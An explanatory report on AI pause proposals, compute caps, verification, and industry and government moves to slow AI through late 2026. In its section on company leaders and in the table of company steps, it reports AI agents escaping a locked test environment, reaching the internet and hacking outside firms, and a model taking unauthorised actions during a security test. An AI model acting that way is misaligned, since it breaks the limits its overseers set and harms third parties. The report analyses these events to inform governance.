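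A pause that started now would therefore be cruder than the treaty Scher and colleagues describe. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that such a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work. This matters a great deal for whether governments would agree to a pause, because only a full shutdown would cut off AI services that people already use.

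Inference is also harder to check than training. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips, which inspectors can look for, but two inference jobs can look alike even if one is writing emails and the other is designing a better AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved so much since then that a treaty signed today would probably have to cover inference too.

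### Stopping production instead

Barnett and colleagues outline a moratorium on making new AI chips, which is the proposal closest to Gwern's. It avoids most of the difficulty of checking how chips are used, because rival governments would only need to confirm that a few dozen advanced factories had stopped making them. Satellites and electricity use would provide good evidence of that.

Existing chips are the weakness in controlling supply. Barnett and colleagues argued in July 2025 that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades without controlling existing chips, provided that governments acted soon. Four months later, the same three researchers and a fourth argued in the treaty proposal that tracking only new chips would be insufficient, because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips. The moratorium would stop chip production and the treaty would not, but the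 concern about unmonitored chips still applies to the moratorium.

The July paper cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If growth has followed the first forecast, the world already has about five times as much as when the paper was written. A moratorium could still prevent the next increase, and the existing stock would shrink as chips wore out, but the moratorium would now start from a much more dangerous level.

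### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of these plans often compare advanced chips with uranium, because nuclear inspectors control weapons partly by controlling the material. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because governments can detect, count and withhold it, and because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Enriched uranium has much the same properties.

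Uranium has few uses besides reactors and bombs, while chips are in everything from phones to washing machines. This difference, the usual objection to comparing the two, is a strong argument against restricting chips in general. It is a weaker argument against the treaty, which would monitor large clusters of AI chips and put few limits on other chips among its members. But AI chips also have many ordinary uses. Hospitals, banks and scientists rely on models that run on them, and the same chip can train a new model at night and run a customer-service model by day.

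Inspectors can often distinguish peaceful from military uranium by measuring a sample. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Uranium is also radioactive, so tiny traces can reveal undeclared work long afterwards. No measurement of an AI chip could show what somebody intends to train on it.

Another difference is that the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb depends on physics and has hardly changed since 1945, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability.

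The number of sites to monitor also differs. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A similar agency could probably watch the largest AI data centres, which are far fewer, but it would struggle if every university with one powerful server had to keep that server under guard. The nuclear comparison therefore supports inspecting large sites more than it supports the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, and it gives very little guidance on how to monitor research.

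### Whether enforcement would need too much power

Some critics fear the enforcement of a ban more than they fear AI. They share the worry that a long ban would need a worldwide police state, and add that whoever ran it might never give up the power. Sastry and colleagues, who support regulating compute, also warn that badly designed rules could threaten privacy and centralise power.

The proposed treaty's text gives the critics some support. Any AI development that exceeded its limits without permission would be "assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A university that trained a harmless model above the limit could therefore legally count as a threat to everyone on Earth, and the treaty allows force against such threats. Other countries could recommend changes, but only the founders and any council members they later added could adopt them. The penalties for researchers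 might need to be severe, and one of the two states in charge would be authoritarian, with a long record of surveilling its own citizens.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control sensitive exports and restrict some research. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and public reporting. Barnett and colleagues argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take much more intrusive measures than preventing it.

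The comparison with a superintelligent company persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely and fairly near. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting decades of surveillance to avoid a distant danger. The safeguards also depend on governments that could remove them in an emergency, when people would most need them.

The objection is much stronger against restricting research than against controlling chips. Tracking chips and inspecting large data centres would mostly affect companies and would intrude on private life little more than nuclear inspection does. Interviewing scientists, following their careers and punishing them for publishing an idea would seriously restrict freedom, and would affect more people the longer the halt lasted. Governments could leave research alone and accept a shorter delay, whose length would depend on how quickly better algorithms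 made up for the missing chips.

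## How long a limit on computing would delay AI

Suppose governments cap the number of operations that anyone may use to train a model, but leave research alone. Let *R* be the number of operations that a dangerous capability would take with today's methods, *T* the cap, and *a* the factor by which better methods reduce the requirement each year. After *t* years the capability takes *R*/*a*ᵗ operations, so the cap stops binding after

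*t* = ln(*R*/*T*) / ln(*a*) years.

The table applies this to a capability that takes 1,000 times as many operations as the cap allows.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Years until the cap stops binding | Extra years for a gap ten times larger |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 17 | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 0.6 |

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports estimates of past progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The 1.5-fold rate illustrates what governments might achieve if they also restricted research. Nobody knows *R*, as Scher and colleagues admit in explaining their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations.

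If the cap does not affect progress, starting the same cap two years later would not change the date when it stops binding. But until it began, anyone with enough chips could train the dangerous model.

Governments could also lower the cap as methods improved, but not for long. One H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year. A cap that started at 10²⁴ operations and fell threefold every year would reach that level in just over three years, and inspectors would then have to track individual chips.

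### Why the estimates differ so much

The figure of 3 comes from the study by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith used. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023, but only their *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability on a benchmark index, and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's subjective weights was 60-fold. Scher's forecast for the following year was only 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

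Estimates of this kind depend on a handful of models, and outsiders can only guess how much compute went into training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, the first author of the study behind the figure of 3, gives an example that leads to an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which implies an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Ho's personal best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

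Scher's estimate measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that somebody already has. They can do this partly by distillation, which can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation requires an existing model, so the figure of 60 is probably too high for a cap meant to prevent a new capability, though it may be about right for how soon others could match an existing one.

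Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of publicly known methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, but the models were tiny by current standards and the experiment left out later stages of training. If data matters this much in large models too, restricting work on algorithms while letting companies improve their data would slow progress much less than governments expected.

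### Whether a cap would slow research too

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might reduce *a* as well as *T*. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models used. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

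Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for supporters of a cap. They removed improvements from a small model and found that most had saved little compute, less than tenfold in total. The exception was the transformer, introduced in 2017. It processes a whole passage at once, while its predecessor read one word after another. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one, and they estimate that it reached about 350 times at the training budgets of 2023. Together with a better balance between model size and data, the transformer accounts for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

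If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from developers using more and more compute on two old ones. A cap on compute would stop those gains from growing. The weakness is that they extrapolated from experiments more than 10,000 times smaller than the compute budgets of 2023.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. According to Barnett's figures, the original transformer experiments used eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/250 of the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would start monitoring. Someone could still have invented the transformer under a strict cap, but might not have learned how valuable it was. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found the same pattern in small models, where some techniques helped at every size and others made models worse until they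 were large enough. They conclude that limits on hardware could slow progress but not stop it.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much a cap would hurt research, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. But researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully, so the figures may instead overstate the harm. The median compute used to develop an improvement grew about 2.5 times a year, and if that continues it will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. A cap at that level would then interfere with research much more than it would have in 2025.

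Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the dependence with an equation from the economics of growth. If *A* is the efficiency of current methods and *E* the compute available for experiments, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra compute helps. If *E* stays constant, progress slows as the easy ideas run out, and the cap lasts for

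((*R*/*T*)^β − 1) / (β ln *a*) years,

where *a* is now the rate at the start. For the gap of 1,000 and a starting rate of 3, the cap lasts 14 years if β is 0.2 and 56 years if it is 0.5. (With β at 0.5, the rate of progress halves each time methods become four times as efficient.) The simple formula gave 6.3 years, so the answer depends enormously on a number that nobody has measured well. These longer delays also require governments to freeze all the compute used for experiments. A cap on the size of each training run would not do that, because developers could buy more chips and run more small experiments.

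### If chips stopped improving but factories kept making them

Halting progress in chip design would slow the growth of AI compute less than many people expect, at least at first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Better chips explain only a small part of that growth, since compute per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Most of the rest came from companies spending more. If chips had stopped improving and spending had grown just as fast, compute would still have grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

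Whitfill and colleagues provide a way to translate this into capability. They measure capability by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They argue that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in task length does too. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families whose training methods were the same, and found a roughly steady relationship over a 10,000-fold range of compute. If they are right, a stall in chips would have lengthened the doubling time from seven months to about eight and a half.

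But spending cannot keep tripling every year. Whitfill and colleagues also made a forecast using OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, an AI that succeeds at a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds four times out of five is delayed by seven years. The forecast assumes that chips keep getting cheaper to use, and the delays would be longer if they did not.

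A stall might also prevent some inventions altogether. A reader commenting on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had never become cheaper, most of the clever algorithms would not exist, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error needed to find them. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture that nobody can test.

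Predictions of a hard stop have done badly so far. In the 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin pointed out that processors had become 90,000 times faster in 20 years, while the connection to memory had improved only 30 times. Constantin calculated that if memory remained the limit, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, and something like GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Constantin had also listed several ways around the memory problem, including stacked memory and better algorithms, and engineers used both.

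### Research by AI systems that already exist

All these calculations assume that research continues to depend on people or on compute for experiments. A cap on training would not stop companies from using their existing models as researchers, and those models are getting good at it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

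Whether full automation would make progress accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If doubling total research effort doubles the efficiency of AI methods, *r* is 1. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough extra AI labour to make the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacle, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. At that pace, closing the 1,000-fold gap would take less than eight months instead of 6.3 years.

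Limited compute for experiments is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute, using two models that give opposite answers. Labour is a good substitute in the first model but almost no substitute in the second, which assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Ho, writing in a personal capacity for Epoch AI, now thinks an explosion is less likely, because past gains may have depended heavily on larger training runs, but does not rule it out. A limit on compute would therefore work best if the second model is right, and could fail within a year or two of full automation if the first is.

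Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it work on a problem for longer. Early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. At 3 times a year, that is about two years' progress, and a cap on training does not limit it. Each further step in performance usually takes several times as much computing as the last. *The Closing Window* suggests that running a model long enough to be dangerous might require a cluster so large that inspectors would already be monitoring it.

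### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversing it | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training, or gain ability by running for longer; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can operate without people |
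| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
| Possible | Developers evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; governments will not punish violations |

The first group mostly involves information. People cannot unlearn a published algorithm. A leading open model fits in about a terabyte of storage, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control inference, which may take only a few chips.

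The "catastrophically dangerous" category also includes a model that could do no direct harm but could substantially help to build one that would. By that definition, companies that automate their own research may cross the line without anyone noticing. The paper warns that nobody can identify these points of no return in advance, so it recommends acting early.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and an irreversible loss does not necessarily make restraint fail. For example, if algorithms improve threefold a year, each year of progress permanently uses up one year of the 6.3-year delay but leaves the rest. The release of a dangerous model is different, because a cap on later training could not undo it.

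### Overhang

A pause with an end date can also build up an overhang of unused chips and methods, which shortens the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a company whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. If it paused for the first 12 months and then resumed development as usual, Gan's equations imply that it would finish in month 23, only about five months later than without the pause. It would fit 18 months of development into 11, leaving safety researchers less time with each new model.

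AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for this pattern in several hundred graphs of progress from two collections, one of 135 technologies and one of 21 case studies. An example would be a steady trend that some outside event interrupted, followed by a burst of growth as people used inputs that had improved in the meantime. The paper reports no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, because the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, and private buyers could get them from the late 1950s. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then advanced suddenly, but for technical reasons specific to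 each. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended than before it began, which does not suggest a sudden fall in the cost of alcohol.

AI Impacts offers three explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, rules replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban, and may be slow to return. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly without that demand.

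The third explanation is much weaker for current proposals. Most would let people keep using existing models, so companies would keep buying chips. AI can also use a better input more easily than racing cars could. Developers could train a larger model on more chips without a fundamental redesign, whereas a car needed a new design to use a jet engine. The survey is better evidence about bans that governments impose and then partly lift than about a pause that they end on a fixed date, as promised. The researchers still consider overhang plausible for AI, but not the most likely result.

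Governments could prevent most of the jump by raising the limit in steps. Gan points out that a company starting a year late would have four times as much compute, so it could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half and spend the rest on safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that does this after a period devoted to safety research runs an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Those figures come from a forecasting group's judgements and assume that safety research is productive enough to make good use of the time.

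### Who would get there first

A cap on computing affects who can build advanced AI as well as when. A group that secretly used ten times the permitted compute would reach a given capability before everyone who obeyed the rule. Its lead would be about seven months if methods became 60 times more efficient each year, 2.1 years if they became 3 times more efficient, and 5.7 years if they became 1.5 times more efficient. Restricting research slows these gains, which lengthens the delay but also makes cheating more rewarding, so a stricter agreement needs better inspectors.

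If one country held back alone, its rivals would take the lead long before any cap lost its effect. The forecasters whose figures Gan uses think a rival would need about a year to catch up with a stalled leader. Scher and colleagues estimated half that time for China.

Once a worldwide cap that everybody obeyed no longer prevented the dangerous capability, that capability would be within reach of every group allowed to train up to the limit, not just the two or three richest companies. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, that could include many universities and small firms. Large developers might keep some advantage, since Gundlach and colleagues find that new algorithms have helped them most. But governments would still have to replace the cap with something else during the years it delayed the capability.

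A cap on compute can prevent advanced AI permanently only if progress in methods also stops or reaches a physical limit. That limit appears distant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, based on the computation a human brain performs by adulthood. A method that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore provide about 100 times the improvement needed to close the 1,000-fold gap in compute.

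## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

Since 2023, scientists, company employees and chief executives have publicly called for AI development to slow down or stop. In the second half of 2026, two companies held back some of their own training for weeks at a time.

### Two appeals that no laboratory followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

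No laboratory paused. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, which released its first model that November. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within the six months, but this was because such models took longer to build.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants a slower pace but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI from the models of 2023, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. This is a fair objection to pausing for safety research, but the signers also wanted time to develop shared safety rules and government oversight, and that work could have started without better models.

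In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This would be a conditional moratorium, though its conditions might never be met. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, and no government adopted it.

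### Why company leaders changed their position

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. The same day it became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

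A week later, employees of the leading American AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post from the next day, counts 1,224 signatures. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Nolan says they wanted tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The signers were therefore asking for the ability to slow down, which is much easier to support than a slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours.

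Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason for pacing AI was that it had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

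Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," while Musk wrote only "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. Musk had endorsed an earlier slowdown and then started an AI company. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was split. None of the three men who replied to Amodei named a date, a limit or a model that his company would postpone.

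In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally.

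The speed limit is the most specific of these. After training a model significantly better than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each AI system builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it has done.

### What the companies did

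Companies have taken some steps that cost them something.

| When, in 2026 | Company | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Disclosed by 1 September | Anthropic | Paused training of some unreleased models after two incidents | Several weeks |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced employee-like access for six outside evaluators | Continuing |
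| Mid-November | OpenAI | Announced agreements with four outside groups to work inside the company | Continuing |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Adopted a trial wait before a new frontier model helps to build the next | 14 days per model |

The two summer pauses were responses to accidents. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, and it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Such a pause is a safety measure,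 like stopping a production line after an accident, rather than a policy of slowing AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

The November delay is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei says Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the run further if necessary. The delay runs from November to January, so its final length was still unknown in early December.

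Outsiders also cannot tell how much work the pause stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. That offers some protection, but only if an employee is willing to risk a very well-paid job.

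The outside evaluators are meant to provide better evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto reports by the six evaluators from the non-profit METR, but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a more limited arrangement, in which each group works within an agreed scope and OpenAI can ask it to delay publication. Neither arrangement slows research by itself, but developers in a pacing agreement would need a way to show one another what they were doing, and they had almost none until this autumn.

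### How much delay the steps bought

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of Anthropic's steps with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a pause. The model's first milestone is an AI that fully automates AI research, and its second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Step | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
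|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this modelled figure is slightly too low. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement to a model. The pretraining delay has little effect because it holds up one model once, while researchers continue their other work. A waiting period delays every round of improvement because it applies to each new model.

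Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its place at the front without making dangerous AI arrive noticeably later, because its rivals keep working. The delay would then mainly affect who builds it first.

### Whether progress slowed

Progress has slowed if the best models, whoever makes them, improve less each month than they used to. Release dates are weak evidence of this, since a company can finish a model and keep it for internal use. The total compute used for training and experiments would be much better evidence, but companies do not publish it. Capability tests are available, but they are too imprecise to detect pauses this short. The pauses covered part of the work at two companies. Even if every developer in the world had stopped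 for six weeks, the longest task AI could complete afterwards would be about 13 per cent shorter than otherwise, assuming that this length still doubles every seven months, the rate measured up to 2025.

The available evidence points to continued rapid progress. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Leading models scored under 1 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March. In November, Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A single test can mislead, because developers may prepare for it, and progress might have been slightly faster without the pauses. But nobody has produced a measurement showing that AI development slowed in 2026.

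### Washington

Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Yet in June his administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most capable models, including one called Fable, which was a stricter stop than any company had chosen. *AI #173*, a newsletter written on the seventh day of the freeze, reports that officials would let Fable return once Anthropic had fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round its safeguards. It argues that such a fix was impossible, because a model that can write secure code also knows how to break insecure code.

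The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who thought export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it also kept the models from allies who needed them for cyber defence. An executive order earlier that month had given the government no mechanism for stopping a release, so officials used export control, which was designed for something else. The episode is good evidence that a government can take a model away from its users within days, but poor evidence about slowing development. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the dangerous steps may happen inside a company before the public sees the model, and that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to react.

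On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the name Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

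The accord is not legally binding and has no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord may make development safer if the companies keep their word, but none of its four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI.

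Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, none of which was law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a slowdown because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

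Early in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres. He cited job losses, harm to democracy and the danger of people losing control of AI. Inspectors could easily enforce such a moratorium because the building sites are too large to hide. But companies could keep using their existing data centres and build new ones abroad.

The effect of this proposal depends heavily on when it begins. In one calculation with the AI Futures Project's model, ending all growth in AI compute at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Ending growth two years later delayed it by only about a year, to March 2031, because companies would have built so much more computing capacity by then. The calculation assumes a complete freeze, which an American ban on construction would not achieve.

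### Paris and Beijing

Governments elsewhere have mostly issued statements. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict agreement would have left out some of the most important developers.

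Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger of AI in much stronger terms. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an explosion in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Neither statement commits China to a slower pace. But if its leaders believe the warning, China and the United States may be closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma. The two countries have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

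Distrust remains an obstacle. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which is not an official statement, examines Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause alongside the company's work for the US Department of Defense. It describes Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a protective layer around those military ties. An American executive who supports both a slowdown and tighter chip controls will have trouble persuading readers in Beijing that the two are unrelated.

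### What the public thinks

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, and this was already true before the hacking incidents of the summer.

| Poll of US adults in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The polls' questions differ slightly in wording, and the September one was about AI in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16 per cent of respondents were not sure, which may explain why fewer people chose the other answers. The September poll covered 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The February and September figures are similar, which suggests that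 the summer's incidents did not change many minds, though comparisons between different pollsters' questions are inexact.

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In September 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view. A poll by YouGov (2026) at the end of May found a narrower gap, with 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans agreeing.

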